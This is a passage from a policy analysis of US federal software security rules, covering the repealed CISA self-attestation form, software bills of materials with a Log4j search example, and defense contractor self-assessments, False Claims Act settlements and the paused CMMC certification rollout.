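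Agencies also did not have to collect forms from the makers of components inside a product. The maker of the finished product had to answer for how it chose and monitored those components. This spared agencies from pursuing thousands of volunteer programmers and gave the duty to the company best placed to inspect the components.

Both memoranda were addressed to agencies. Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors* notes that the FAR Council still had to write a rule to make this internal compliance exercise part of the acquisition process. The Commerce Department did not expect that rule before the first deadline, so each agency wrote its own procedure in the meantime.

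### What the vendor signed

CISA and OMB released the common form on March 11, 2024. The signer declares that, to the best of their knowledge, the company "presently makes consistent use" of practices under four headings, which CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* set out in full:

- Secure environments. The company separates and protects the systems on which it develops and builds software, requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), logs and audits access, encrypts credentials and other sensitive data, and watches for intrusions.
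- Trusted source code. It makes a good-faith effort, with automated tools or something comparable, to keep its own code and outside components secure.
- Provenance. It keeps records of where its code and components came from.
- Vulnerabilities. It checks for them continually and before each release, has a policy or process for dealing with those it finds, and runs a program through which outsiders can report more.

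The heading on secure environments relates most clearly to the SolarWinds attack. A vendor that isolates its build system and audits every access to it is harder to compromise that way and more likely to notice an attack.

The wording leaves vendors a good deal of room, however. They must use encryption "to the extent practicable and based on risk" and keep provenance records to the greatest extent feasible. The November 2023 draft had stated the provenance duty without qualification. A vendor must have a process for addressing flaws before release but does not promise to fix them. The phrase "To the best of my knowledge" was also added during drafting, after CISA had received 110 public comments on the first version.

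These qualifications protect an honest executive who cannot personally inspect every server. The form includes a warning that willfully false information may be a crime, but the qualifications weaken that threat by making a false statement harder to prove. A company with an undiscovered intruder in its build system could sign the form without lying.

The chief executive, or a designated employee with authority to bind the company, must sign the form. One form can cover a single product, several products or everything the company makes. The attestation applies to future versions. If the company stops following the practices, it must tell every agency that received the form.

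CISA did not require vendors to submit any evidence with a signed form. A vendor attached a document only if it relied on an outside assessment, in which case nobody at the company needed to sign the form.

### When a vendor could not sign

A vendor that fell short on some practices could name them, describe how it limited the risk, and submit a plan to fix the shortfalls. Under the original memorandum, an agency satisfied with these documents could keep using the software. The 2023 update also required the agency to ask OMB to extend the deadline. If the agency did not ask, or found the documents unsatisfactory, it had to stop using the software. If several agencies depended on the same vendor, OMB could appoint one of them to lead the follow-up.

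The Commerce Department's procedure shows what this meant for an ordinary purchase. From June 8, 2024, every new request for information technology, however small, went to the office of the chief information officer with a checklist. If the purchase included critical software that was not exempt, staff took these steps:

1. They looked for an existing form in CISA's online repository or on the vendor's website.
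2. If there was none, the contracting officer asked the vendor for one.
3. If the vendor sent other documents instead of a form, the program office requested an extension.
4. If the vendor sent nothing adequate, the program office looked for a different product whose maker had signed.
5. If no alternative existed, the department asked OMB for a waiver and put the purchase on hold. If OMB refused, it cancelled the purchase.

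OMB allowed waivers only in exceptional circumstances and for limited periods, and its director had to consult the national security advisor about each one. On paper, this was stricter than the Orange Book regime, in which agencies waived requirements themselves. But the waiver process was burdensome for a small software license, and an agency had a strong incentive to accept a weak plan of action rather than lose software its staff relied on.

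The rules discouraged public exposure of weak vendors. They barred both the agency and the vendor from publishing documents that described a shortfall, since attackers could use them. A vendor could post a completed attestation, and agencies could rely on the public copy. Private customers could read it too, but they would learn little if nearly every vendor posted the same form.

### Deadlines, estimates and missing totals

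The revised deadlines were June 8, 2024, for critical software and September 8 for the rest. Agencies began asking for forms that June, according to Wiley's *Policy Patches*. GSA announced that it would collect them for all affected software from the first date, while Commerce started with critical software. CISA's Shon Lyublanovits described the rollout as "crawl, walk, run" in Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA seeks feedback on final common form for secure software self-attestation* (2024).

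The most detailed official numbers are forecasts from CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). The agency estimated that 16,688 software producers would submit about three forms each, and that each form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. It put the cost to the public at $13,264,954, or roughly $800 per producer, a tiny fraction of what cloud providers spent on FedRAMP.

The $800 covers only the paperwork. A vendor that had to rebuild its development network to sign honestly would spend far more. Agency staff also had to find, request and file the forms. CISA did not estimate either cost in the notice.

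In the notice, CISA also forecast that 14,105 producers, or 85 percent of those it expected to submit forms, would fall short and have to write a plan of action. It did not explain the figure, which may have been a cautious budgeting assumption. Taken at face value, it means that most vendors could not yet meet the minimum. At six hours each, the plans would take 84,630 hours a year, slightly more than the 83,432 that CISA allotted to first-time forms.

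In the 2023 update, OMB also committed to start collecting figures within a year on products that did not meet the minimum. CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), a questionnaire that agencies must answer under federal information security law, asked how many products needed an attestation and how many attestations the agency had collected. It also asked how many extensions and waivers the agency had requested, with separate answers for critical and other software. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) described the new questions as a way to track agencies' progress.

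No public total has come to light for forms submitted, products covered, plans accepted, extensions or waivers. CISA's repository might supply some of these totals, but the government's data catalog lists it as non-public. OMB reported in late 2024 that 52 percent of the largest agencies had reached more than 90 percent of the 2021 order's milestones. The order also covered encryption, logging and much else, so that figure is a poor measure of progress on attestation.

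### From validation to repeal

In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have added the missing check. Vendors were to submit machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence, and CISA was to validate a sample. The order also sought to add the requirement to the FAR.

President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, many in the industry took this as a sign that the new administration disliked the form. But Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that Trump left the 2021 order in force, including the basic duty to collect attestations. Agencies still had to collect the forms for the next seven months, although the plan to check them was gone.

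The duty ended on January 23, 2026, when Russell Vought's memorandum M-26-05 rescinded both of Young's memoranda. Vought wrote that they had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that they had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had failed to address insecure hardware.

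The memorandum cites no data for these claims. "Unproven" is fair, since nobody had published evidence that the form improved security. "Burdensome" is harder to judge. CISA's estimate of the paperwork is small for a company that sells software to the government, but there is no estimate of the work a vendor must do before it can sign, or of the work the form creates for agencies. The complaint about hardware is accurate, since the form covers software development, but OMB could have added a hardware requirement.

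The form and NIST's framework are now optional, but agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their own risks. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns vendors that they can no longer rely on one federal standard and will have to follow each agency's requirements. If many agencies write their own requirements, vendors will face the duplication that FedRAMP was set up to remove from cloud computing.

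It is unclear how many have done so. Soon after the repeal, Covington's lawyers wrote that it was uncertain whether and how quickly agencies would develop their own processes. Some existing procedures do not lapse automatically. Commerce's 2024 memorandum, for instance, stays in effect until the department rescinds it or it is incorporated into the FAR. The form's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act expires on March 31, 2027, and an agency that wants to keep collecting the form after that will need OMB to renew the approval.

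### Empty paperwork or an unfinished trial

Critics can point out that the form tested no software, required no evidence to support the signature, and let vendors qualify several of the most important promises. A careless vendor and a careful one could submit identical forms, which is the problem Ross Anderson described with his two firewalls. Once the validation plan was gone, vendors also had less reason to fear that anyone would check their claims.

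Defenders can answer that a form can change behavior without testing anything. An engineer who has spent years asking for money to isolate the build servers has a much better argument once the chief executive has to sign. The mandate also had little time to work. When OMB ended the requirement, agencies had been collecting forms for critical software for less than 20 months and for other software for less than 17. One critic told CyberScoop that the repeal was the "first major policy step back" on cybersecurity.

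The critics are right that a signed form was weak evidence about any particular product, but the mandate may still have had an effect. The records that would settle this may already exist, because the form has a box for vendors that sign after an extension or waiver. If thousands of vendors first submitted a plan of action and later ticked that box, the mandate probably pushed many of them to change how they worked, as CISA's 85 percent forecast would suggest. If nearly all signed at the first attempt, either CISA badly underestimated vendors and there was little for the form to improve, or many vendors signed for things they were not doing.

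An audit could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose inspectors visited 200 randomly chosen vendors that had signed. A signature would be reasonable evidence of what a company does if they found ten vendors not following the practices, but almost no evidence if they found 100. CISA's sampling under Executive Order 14144 would have produced a figure of this kind.

Even if every form were truthful, that would not prove the mandate had improved anything, because vendors might have followed the practices all along. To test for an effect, a researcher would need to know when vendors adopted the practices, and to compare those that sold to agencies with similar ones that did not. A sharp rise in isolated build systems among federal suppliers in 2023 and 2024, but not among the other vendors, would be good evidence of an effect. Counting attacks like the one on SolarWinds would be much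 less useful, since they are rare and can go unnoticed for months.

The easiest place to start is the fiscal 2025 questionnaire, from which OMB could publish government-wide totals of attestations, extensions and waivers without revealing any one vendor's weaknesses.

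## Software bills of materials: ingredient lists as a condition of sale

Vendors used the attestation form to vouch for their software development practices. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of one product, and an agency can check part of that list on its own computers.

### What the list contains

Most software includes code that other people wrote, and that code often includes code from others too. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* compares a software bill of materials (SBOM) to the ingredient label on packaged food. The table shows the core of an SBOM for GrantTrack, an invented program for managing grants. Log4j is the only real component listed.

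| Component | Version | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| GrantTrack | 4.2 | (the product itself) |
| web-forms | 3.1 | GrantTrack |
| report-builder | 2.7 | GrantTrack |
| log4j-core | 2.14.1 | report-builder |
| pdf-writer | 1.9 | report-builder |

A real SBOM is a file for other software to read, usually in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. It gives each component a standard identifier, so a search does not depend on how the vendor spells the component's name. The lists can be long. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) describes one JavaScript project with 7,179 components, of which 4,930 were tools that only its developers needed.

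### Finding Log4j

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Thousands of products contained the library, often several layers down, and many customers had no idea which ones. An agency with SBOMs for its software could have proceeded like this:

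1. A security advisory names the component and the affected versions, here log4j-core from 2.0 to 2.14.1.
2. The agency searches all its SBOMs for that identifier and finds version 2.14.1 in GrantTrack 4.2.
3. The dependency column shows that report-builder brings Log4j in. The agency therefore probably needs an update from GrantTrack's vendor and can't safely swap the library itself.
4. Staff look up which machines run GrantTrack 4.2 and start with those that face the internet.
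5. They check whether the vendor has issued a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) notice, which states whether a known flaw affects a product.
6. They install the update or disconnect the machines, then confirm that the new SBOM lists a repaired version.

The fourth step needs an inventory of the agency's own software, which no vendor can supply. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure* (January 2026) found that the department had no accurate inventory of its critical software and might therefore respond slowly to a compromise. Without an accurate inventory, a department could learn from an SBOM that GrantTrack was vulnerable but not know where it was running.

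### What a component list leaves out

An SBOM does not reveal mistakes in the vendor's own code. It probably would not have exposed the SolarWinds back door either, because the attackers hid it in the company's own part of the product. SBOMs may come to cover less of a product's code. In CyberScoop's *The slow rise of SBOMs meets the rapid advance of AI*, Sounil Yu of the security company Knostic said that AI tools can already write programs that use no outside libraries. Such a program would have an almost empty SBOM. Brian Fox of Sonatype, a company that tracks open-source components, said it was "kind of insane" to think all software will be written this way.

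The list also does not show whether a program ever runs the vulnerable part of a component. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) tested three scanners on the SBOMs of several test programs that contained an older Log4j flaw. The scanners flagged every program, including one that had no path to the flawed code.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) measured how often this happens in 16 open-source projects. The researchers ran two scanners and checked every alert by hand. They confirmed nine of the 113 reported vulnerabilities, all in four projects. The other 92 percent were false alarms, mostly about code that the project never ran. Tracing which functions call which others removed 61.9 percent of the false alarms, but this is much easier with source code, which buyers of proprietary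 software usually don't have. The sample is small, and the rate of false alarms for commercial products could be quite different.

### Minimum elements and the option to ask

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published the first minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021. They included seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependencies, the SBOM's author and the time the SBOM was written. Only top-level components were required, so an SBOM for GrantTrack could have met the minimum without listing Log4j.

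CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, co-authored with the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign organizations, replaced that list on July 29, 2026. It has 17 fields, including new ones for each component's license, a hash (a fingerprint computed from the component's file), the SBOM author's digital signature, and the stage of development at which the author made the SBOM. An SBOM should now cover components at every depth, and its author should mark missing information as unknown or deliberately withheld.

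This is guidance, and CISA says it creates no new requirements. No general duty to supply SBOMs for federal sales ever took effect, though academic papers often describe them as compulsory. Allan Friedman, who led the work on the 2021 elements, told CyberScoop that President Biden's 2021 order was clearly meant to produce such a duty in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Neither NIST nor OMB fully spelled it out. The 2022 attestation memorandum only let an agency ask for an SBOM in a solicitation, based on how critical the software was or on the agency's judgment, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Government Issues Software Security Procurement Guidance* (2022).

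The January 2026 memorandum, M-26-05, changed much less for SBOMs than for attestation, since agencies can still ask for an SBOM. Vought wrote that a contract for a cloud platform should require an SBOM of the "runtime production environment" on request. Inside Government Contracts takes this to mean the live system that customers use, not a test version. CISA warns that cloud services change so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both provider and customer, which may be why the memorandum calls for SBOMs on request.

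Some buyers ask for a software bill of materials. Contractors for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will have to document components throughout their supply chains, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

### Different tools, different lists

Recent studies give reasons to doubt one of CISA's arguments for the tougher elements, that the technology has improved enough since 2021 for recipients to expect accurate data.

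In the largest study, *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 public projects in October 2024 and again, with newer versions, a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. In the first round, the tools' package lists agreed only 7.84 to 12.77 percent of the time, depending on the programming language. Tools reported licenses correctly in fewer than 20 percent of cases. The main problems remained a year later.

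Zhou and colleagues think such results reflect poor input more than poor tools. Developers typically declare only the components they use directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file records the exact version of every component the project installed, including indirect dependencies. For 1,936 projects with lock files across four programming languages, two popular tools (Syft and Trivy) listed every component correctly and agreed perfectly.

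Prado and colleagues also used lock files, from 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, but found large gaps in what the tools reported. The table shows the average share of a project's lock-file components that each tool reported.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from how Syft and Trivy treat components that only developers use, such as testing tools. Trivy leaves them out by default, while Syft includes them or leaves them out depending on which program installed them. Either choice is defensible, since these components do not run on the customer's machine but attackers can use them to get into the vendor's. When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs.

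None of the three tools filled in the required supplier field for any component. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in SBOMs that the code-hosting site GitHub generated for 10,000 projects. None of those SBOMs fully met the 2021 minimum, let alone the 2026 version.

All four studies used public projects. A vendor that makes the list while building its own product has better information and may do better. Still, the results suggest that a contract clause asking only for "an SBOM" is too vague. The clause should say whether the list must include developers' tools, and require that it be made from exact versions at build time.

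### Whether anyone reads them

NIST tells federal buyers that SBOM data will probably not improve their supply-chain security if they can't take it in, analyze it and act on it. There is little public evidence on how many agencies can do this. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) provides the best of it, and reports on a one-day meeting in August 2024 with 14 practitioners from 10 agencies.

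The participants described particular trouble with classified systems. If searching an SBOM reveals a flaw in a weapon, the information becomes more highly classified, so staff often cannot analyze an SBOM on the network where they produced it. Ordinary SBOM tools would spill classified data and force a network to shut down. One participant also worried that a repository of SBOMs for all civilian systems would be a valuable target for a foreign government, though a single SBOM would not. The account shows that these problems exist but not how common they are.

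Companies seem to have had similar difficulties. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 people at nine software producers in 2022 and 2023 and scored each company's practices from 0 (not started) to 1 (fully adopted). The average score was 0.19 for delivering SBOMs and 0.03 for using suppliers' SBOMs. The lowest score above zero was 0.25, so an average of 0.03 means that one company was just beginning and the other eight had not started. These companies were unusually serious about supply-chain security, so others were probably no further along.

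TechTarget later quoted a security director at Citigroup as saying that financial institutions used to request SBOMs they could not use, but that several were now building systems to process them.

### New tools, medical devices and Europe

Federal interest helped create a market for SBOM tools. CycloneDX's directory has more than 288 listings, according to Prado and colleagues. After the 2022 memorandum, FedScoop's *Software bills of material face long road to adoption* noted that technology for producing SBOMs was ahead of technology for reading them. Generating SBOMs was still the most common function in a survey cited by Prado and colleagues, in which 64 percent of tools could do it.

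Demand for the lists themselves has grown more slowly. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that most software providers still did not supply SBOMs and most customers did not ask for them. Vendors have reason to withhold a list because it could expose them to a lawsuit by revealing that a product breaks the license terms of an open-source component.

Two laws leave vendors less choice. In the United States, a 2023 appropriations act requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to include an SBOM when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require one for nearly all products with digital elements from December 2027. A company that violates the act risks large fines and losing access to the European market.

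Both laws make the SBOM a condition of selling to anyone, whereas an agency's contract clause affects only sales to that agency. They also make a federal request cheaper to meet, because a vendor that already has to produce the list for Europe can send an American agency a copy at almost no cost. But the European list may not be enough. According to CyberScoop, manufacturers have to share only a top-level SBOM, and only with the authorities that supervise the market. GrantTrack's SBOM would name report-builder but not Log4j, and the customer might never see it.

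### A list the buyer can check

Suppose GrantTrack's vendor signs a statement that it keeps its components up to date. To test this, an agency would have to inspect the vendor's development process. If the vendor instead supplies an SBOM, the agency can run a binary analysis tool, which looks for known components in the finished program, and compare the results with the SBOM. CISA and NIST recommend such tools. Because any customer could make this comparison, a vendor takes a bigger risk by supplying a false SBOM than by signing a false statement.

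If the tool finds an unlisted component, the SBOM is incomplete, but the tool can also miss components, so finding none does not prove that the SBOM is complete. A digital signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is accurate. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because, as NIST notes, an SBOM made after the product is built may differ from what the vendor used to build it.

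An agency that finds a vulnerable component may also have to rely on the vendor's word. Because so many of these findings are false alarms, the agency needs to know which flaws matter, and it learns this from a VEX notice written by the vendor. Participants in the 2024 summit distrusted these notices because large vendors benefit from declaring their products unaffected and hardly anyone verifies the claim. One participant wanted audits, and several wanted a public record of notices that had turned out to be wrong, which would let buyers judge a vendor's future notices by its past ones.

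### Bills of materials for AI models

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes proposals that extend the idea to AI models and their training data. CISA and its partners in the G7 group of large economies published minimum elements for AI in May 2026. CISA's general guidance of that July treats AI as software, so the 17 ordinary fields apply. The guidance mentions two kinds of document as possible sources of further information, "model cards" and "data cards", in which developers describe a model or a dataset, but it adds no fields for them.

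For a chatbot, such a list might include:

- the ordinary software that runs the model
- the model's name, version and developer, and a hash of its weights (the numbers that training produces)
- any earlier model from which the developer built it
- the datasets used in training, with their sources and licenses
- the tests the developer ran and the limitations it knows of

If a widely used dataset turned out to contain stolen records or planted examples, an agency could search for affected models much as it would search for software containing Log4j.

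Checking the list would be harder. An agency that runs a model on its own machines can check the hash of the weights against the list, but one that uses a model over the internet has no file to examine. Nobody can reliably reconstruct a full list of training data from the weights, so the agency would have to take that part on trust. An agency would also learn less about the product from the entries. A flawed version of Log4j has the same flaw in every program that includes it, while the same dataset can affect two models differently, depending on what else their developers trained them on and how.

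## Defense contractors: self-assessment, false-claims suits and third-party certification

Defense contractors keep sensitive government information on their own computers, so the Defense Department depends on the security of networks it does not run. About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). For years the department let them report on their own security. To counter false reports, the Justice Department now sues companies under the False Claims Act, and the Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would inspect many companies before they could win a contract. In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the rollout of those outside inspections.

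### How contractors score themselves

Most of the rules concern controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but must be protected by agencies under a law or policy. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for companies that hold such information, from two-factor logins to staff training. Defense contractors with CUI have had to follow it since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies promised to comply by signing contracts that contained a clause requiring it, and usually nobody checked whether they did.

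In 2020 the Defense Department began requiring contractors to score their own compliance. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is −203. A machine shop that has not met four five-point requirements, six three-point ones and ten one-point ones would score 110 − 20 − 18 − 10 = 62. It would enter that score in a department database, along with the date by which it expects to reach 110.

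The department set no minimum score, so a company that honestly reported 62 could still win a contract. The contracting officer mostly checked that a recent score existed. The rule also covered only contracts that the department awarded or extended after November 30, 2020, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*.

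Self-assessment scores can be too high even if nobody lies. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessors, had to meet the same 110 requirements. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed (The Cyber AB, 2026). It blames a conflict of interest, since the staff who run a network must report its weaknesses to bosses who may see them as signs of poor work.

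### What auditors found

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Defense Department between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. The inspector general selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but auditors could evaluate the contracts of only nine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* reported deficiencies at those nine in basic safeguards such as two-factor logins, strong passwords, fixing known vulnerabilities, and protecting CUI on removable media.

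In 2022 the inspector general published a review of ten academic and research contractors. All ten were violating the NIST standard, according to CSIS.

All 19 contractors in these audits had deficiencies. If 15 percent of all contractors had complied fully, there would be less than a 1 in 20 chance that a random sample of 19 included none of them. But these samples were not random, so the audits do not give a compliance rate for the whole industry. They are good evidence that contractors' assurances of compliance were unreliable, though a company that misses one requirement out of 110 may still have a fairly secure network.

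### How a false score becomes a debt

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. In October 2021 the Justice Department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which uses the act against contractors that misstate their security. The DoD Office of Inspector General has supported the initiative's investigations, and its 2023 report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information*, draws on that work and on its own audits.

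A security gap alone does not make a contractor liable. The government must show that the contractor made or caused a false claim for payment. An invoice can count as false if it misleadingly implies that the company has kept an important promise in the contract. Two further conditions decide many cases:

- Knowledge. The company knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The government need not prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake is not enough.
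- Materiality. The falsehood must have been capable of influencing the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding standard. If the government pays in full although it knows about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

The materiality test makes it risky for an agency to tolerate violations. If a program office knows that a supplier scores 62 and keeps paying its invoices, the Justice Department will struggle to argue later that the score mattered. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, used this kind of defense because it had told the government about some of its shortcomings. In 2019 a judge let the case continue because the company had allegedly not disclosed their full extent. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, after the trial began.

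A liable company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of between about $14,000 and $29,000 (in 2025) for each false claim. Anyone who knows of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

Suppose a company sends 24 invoices on a $2 million contract while falsely claiming to meet the standard, and a court decides that poor security made the work worth 10 percent less. The government's loss is $200,000, which the act triples to $600,000. Penalties at the lower rate add $336,000, for a total of $936,000. The whistleblower would receive about $140,000 to $234,000 if the Justice Department took over the case.

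If the company saved $300,000 by skipping the security work, it comes out ahead on average unless its chance of having to pay exceeds 32 percent. Legal fees and a possible ban from future contracts make lying less attractive than these figures alone would make it. The 10 percent is the most doubtful number in the example, because the government did receive the parts or research it ordered, and nobody has a standard way to decide how much less they are worth when the supplier's network was insecure.

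### Five settlements

The table shows five cybersecurity settlements that the Justice Department announced in 2024 and 2025. All five cases began with a whistleblower.

| Defendant | Year | Settlement | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | $250,000 |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
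| Illumina | 2025 | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | $201,250 |

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a self-assessment score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. Cases with such clear evidence of knowledge are probably rare, because a company that doesn't hire a consultant won't have a written warning that its score is wrong.

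Georgia Tech did cyber-defense research for the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two former members of its cybersecurity team sued the university. The government alleged that one laboratory ran no antivirus software until December 2021 because the professor in charge objected to it, and that the university's reported score of 98 was for a campus-wide network that did not exist. Georgia Tech answered that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that no data had leaked.

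Penn State had admitted in its scores that it did not meet some requirements. According to the Justice Department, the university misstated when it would meet them and did not follow through on its plans. The allegations covered 15 contracts and subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The whistleblower was the former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory.

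Illumina's case concerned a product, the gene-sequencing machines it sold to federal agencies. The company allegedly sold them with vulnerable software and without an adequate product security program, while claiming that the software met recognized standards. The government contended that these claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. The offense is obtaining payment with a false statement, so no breach is required, and the Justice Department did not rely on one in the other four cases either.

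Because all five defendants settled, no court decided how much the government had lost. Together they paid about $25 million.

### CMMC's levels and assessors

In late 2019 Congress required the Defense Department to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for its contractors. The department's first version of CMMC drew complaints about complexity and cost, especially from small firms, which make up roughly three quarters of the defense industry. The department simplified the program in 2021 and completed the main rule in October 2024. GAO describes three levels:

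| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | A Defense Department assessment center, every three years |

At every level the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. A false affirmation can lead to a False Claims Act case, so certification adds to the company's legal liability.

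In an outside Level 2 assessment, assessors read policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. A company can pass conditionally with 88 of the 110 points if its remaining gaps are minor enough, and it then has 180 days to close them.

The contractor chooses and pays the assessment firm, as a vendor does under the Common Criteria. As a safeguard, every firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment by the Defense Department's own center. However, a Defense Department audit found gaps in how these firms are authorized, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

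The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Self-assessments became a condition of some new contracts on November 10, 2025. Third-party Level 2 assessments were to follow on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 assessments a year later. From November 2028, CMMC would have applied to every contract it covers.

### What certification costs

Official cost estimates for a single assessment range from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. The Pentagon expected a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 to cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessment firm. The rest is for the company's own work on preparation and documents. The Pentagon assumed that the company would already meet the 110 requirements, as its contracts have obliged it to do since 2017.

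The Small Business Administration (SBA) counts total compliance costs, and its figures are much higher. SBA (2026) estimates up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, about two thirds of the larger figure is for security that the company had already promised, and suspending outside assessments does not remove that cost. CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of this security with the cost of outside assessment.

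A firm with the same 25 percent profit margin as the invented company in the first section needs about $408,000 of defense sales to earn back the Pentagon's figure of $102,000, but nearly $2.4 million to earn back the SBA's figure of $593,800. A newcomer also has to spend the money before it wins its first contract. Suppliers with fixed-price contracts can recover it only by raising later bids, and the Pentagon declined to promise reimbursement for repeat assessments.

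For its own compliance, the Cyber AB hired an outside company to manage much of its security and paid for a practice assessment. It also bought GCC High, the Microsoft service that FedRAMP's reviewers had struggled to examine, and calls it extremely expensive. It considers two-factor logins the most valuable control and much of the required paperwork out of proportion to its benefit.

Some small firms also face requirements that their work does not justify. Large contractors have demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that handle no CUI, in case they receive some later. This protects the large contractor at the subcontractor's expense. Government offices add to the problem by marking documents as CUI inconsistently, which contractors complained about in 2026.

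### Two thousand certificates and a pause

By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had received third-party Level 2 certification, according to The Cyber AB. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that about 80,000 need it, so about 2.5 percent had it three months before the deadline.

The supply of assessors grew quickly, from 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025 to more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors by August 2026. But 80,000 companies on a three-year cycle need almost 27,000 assessments a year, or about 240 for each of 110 firms. The Cyber AB argued that capacity would be sufficient by the end of 2028. In March 2026, GAO criticized the Defense Department for not planning for a shortage. Officials had intended to issue waivers if necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

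On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase and all later ones. It announced the decision in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), under its current name, the Department of War. Self-assessments and the duty to protect data stayed in force, and the department promised some government-led assessments in the meantime. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. MeriTalk quotes her as saying that costs and shortages were driving small businesses and new entrants out of defense contracts.

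None of these announcements gives a count of companies that left. The SBA overstated the shortage of assessors when it said that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to rely on about 100 approved assessors. The 120,000 seem to include firms that could assess themselves, and the 100 were assessment firms, which together employed over a thousand assessors.

The department asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. More than half favored the pause and some reform, Davies said at a conference covered that September in Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). She wants continuous checks instead of point-in-time inspections, and complained that CMMC doesn't cover production-line machinery. In late October the department's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program, according to Federal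 News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

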